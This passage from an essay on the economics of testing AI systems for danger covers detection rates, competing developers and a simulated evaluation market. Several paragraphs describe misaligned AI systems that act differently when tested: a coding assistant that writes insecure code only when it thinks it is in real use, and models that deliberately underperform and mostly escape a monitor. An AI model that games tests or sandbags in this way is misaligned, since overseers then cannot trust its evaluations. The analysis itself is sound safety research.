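Suppose the threshold for concern is level 5 and the detection rate is 0.5 throughout. By the time systems reach level 10, the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that good tests around the threshold are not enough, because a system they miss may go undetected for a long time if the tests for more serious dangers are poor.

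Bova and colleagues also simulate developers that stop investing in new tests as competition increases. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates fall far behind just after systems cross the threshold. A record of accurate tests could therefore give false confidence. Their model leaves out false alarms and assumes all dangers fit on one scale. They acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

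### The model under test may react to the test

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an AI system might change its behaviour because it is being tested, which would make it a third party in the game. A drug in a trial cannot do this. Behaving differently under test doesn't require consciousness or desires. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to eliminate digital organisms that replicated quickly, but the population evolved to replicate slowly only while it was being checked.

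In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it if it never writes insecure code on purpose in those tests. Once released, the assistant will do 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks the assistant is 50% likely to be misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developers did not intend. The table shows what happens if it is misaligned.

| Behaviour of a misaligned system | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs in 10,000 tasks |
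|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with insecure code in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, but unable to tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, and able to tell them apart | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

The middle row assumes that the system gains nothing from a release in which it always behaves well. Its best strategy is therefore to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the system would still pass 37% of the time, but would write insecure code only about once in 10,000 tasks. More tests would reduce the harm in this row without catching more misaligned systems, and would have no benefit in the bottom row.

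Between these two cases, the value of more tests depends on whether the system can recognise real use or only tests. If real use often contains unmistakable signs that it isn't a test, the system can behave well until it sees one, and more tests don't help. If only tests contain signs that give them away, the system's best chance to misbehave is when it sees none. That can also happen during a test, so more tests can catch it.

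When a model deliberately underperforms on a test for dangerous capabilities, the effect is the same as when a manager replaces an alarm with a clean report. The test must then catch more of the other dangerous models to make up for it. An inspector can question managers, but nobody knows what share of dangerous models would underperform, and OpenAI's monitor mostly failed to catch Astra when the company told the model to underperform covertly. A developer that only wants to release its model has little reason to look for underperformance unless the regulator asks.

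Defenders of testing can point out that alarms remain informative and only clean results lose value. As Kovařík and colleagues note, a system that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whatever its aims. Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or will detect scheming by examining a system's internal workings. Others fear that testing will create false confidence and then fail completely once systems are much more capable. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and warn against treating results from their simple models as facts about real systems.

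### Rivals and repeated releases

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition has an ambiguous effect in general on how much information is revealed, although people often expect it to bring out the truth. Their slides on this work describe two drug companies, each of which can reveal which patients its own drug works well for. Each drug works well for a fifth of patients. Half of all patients buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. The table shows the share of patients who buy a company's drug.

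| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals everything | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. If they merged, they would reveal everything, because they would then sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%. So in this case competition leaves patients less informed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition under which competing senders never settle on an outcome less informative than the one they would choose together. Whatever the others reveal, each sender must be able, on its own, to raise the total information to any more informative level that all of them together could reach. Then, if the competitive outcome were less informative than the joint choice, at least one sender would prefer the joint choice and could bring it about alone by revealing more. If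 the condition fails, competition reduces information for some sender preferences. The result assumes that senders have no private information, that all available tests cost the same and that no sender chooses a test at random. It also leaves open the possibility that Blackwell's order cannot rank the competitive outcome against the joint choice.

Drug companies meet the condition if each can commission trials of both drugs, but not if each can test only its own. AI developers can usually test only their own models before release, so the theorem does not imply that competition will improve their tests. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI proposed in September that competing developers test one another's models before release.

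In the running example, the developer's 74% test gives clean results to 700 of the 900 models, and 70 of those 700 are dangerous. A rival that wanted them refused would only have to prove one of the 700 safe. Each of the other 699 would then be slightly more than 10% likely to be dangerous, so the regulator would refuse them all. The developer can fully protect itself only with a perfect test. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that when senders have directly opposed interests, there is always an equilibrium in which they all reveal everything. Real AI companies might oppose each other less, since each will need its own approval later and all may prefer lenient rules.

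The drug example also suggests that rivals may need to coordinate to reveal more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" because such agreements could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

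Rivalry can increase disclosure even when each sender tests only its own product, if the receiver will choose just one. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each sender reveals more as the number of similar rivals grows, and reveals everything in the limit. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) cites a result by Boleslavsky and Cotton that senders reveal more when the receiver can accept only one project than when it can accept both. A customer choosing one AI supplier would create similar competition, but a regulator that can approve every model would not, so the regulator's 10% threshold still leads each developer to choose the 74% test. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders together revealed more than one did, but did not reveal everything.

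Competition also makes delay expensive. In the earlier example where the developer expected to pay $180 million for each dangerous release, a perfect test was worth $24 million to it. If each month of delay costs the developer more than $12 million in lost sales, a perfect test that takes two months is not worth running.

Repeated releases have the opposite effect if a developer can lose the public's trust. Suppose outsiders stop believing a developer's clean results once they discover it released a dangerous model. If they discover half of these releases, and the developer expects to earn more than $200 million from future releases that depend on trust, its expected loss from a dangerous release exceeds the $100 million it earns now. It then wants the most sensitive test available, even if nobody can see the test. This incentive is weak for dangers that are hard to trace to a particular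 model.

### What a simulated market can show

Formal models become unmanageable when many different parties react to one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models make the decisions of the developers, funders and regulator, while in others all the parties follow fixed rules.

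The main experiment compares public tests with private ones by measuring the gap between a developer's published score and how well its model serves customers. In the runs with language models, making all 13 tests private shrank the gap on ten and widened it on three, including a test of clinical reasoning that mostly measures knowledge. Scores on the private version of that test depended more on general reasoning, where developers had invested heavily, so they rose although the models were no more useful to customers. Keeping test tasks secret can therefore make scores more misleading if the secret tasks measure slightly different abilities from the public ones.

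This could happen with real tests, but the simulation doesn't show that it does. The researchers chose how the private versions would differ from the public ones, and that choice largely determined which gaps widened. When they made a test private without changing its content, the gap was about as likely to widen as to shrink. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. It also leaves out the internal capability tests that developers use in release decisions, so it provides little evidence about whether developers weaken those tests.

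In a smaller experiment, the results differed depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the simulated decisions. The evaluator let developers pay for extra attempts and early access to new tests. The market became more concentrated in 30 pairs of runs with fixed rules but less concentrated in two pairs with language models, though neither effect is reliable at these sample sizes. Dave and colleagues caution that language models may repeat patterns from their training data instead of reasoning about a new situation, and that they tend to behave more alike than real decision-makers do.

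Simulated agents can therefore expose a gap in an argument, such as the assumption that secrecy always helps, but they cannot show what Anthropic or OpenAI would do. That would require comparing the simulated decisions with real ones. Dave and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot observe a company's true reasons for its decisions, though evaluators inside the company might see some of them.
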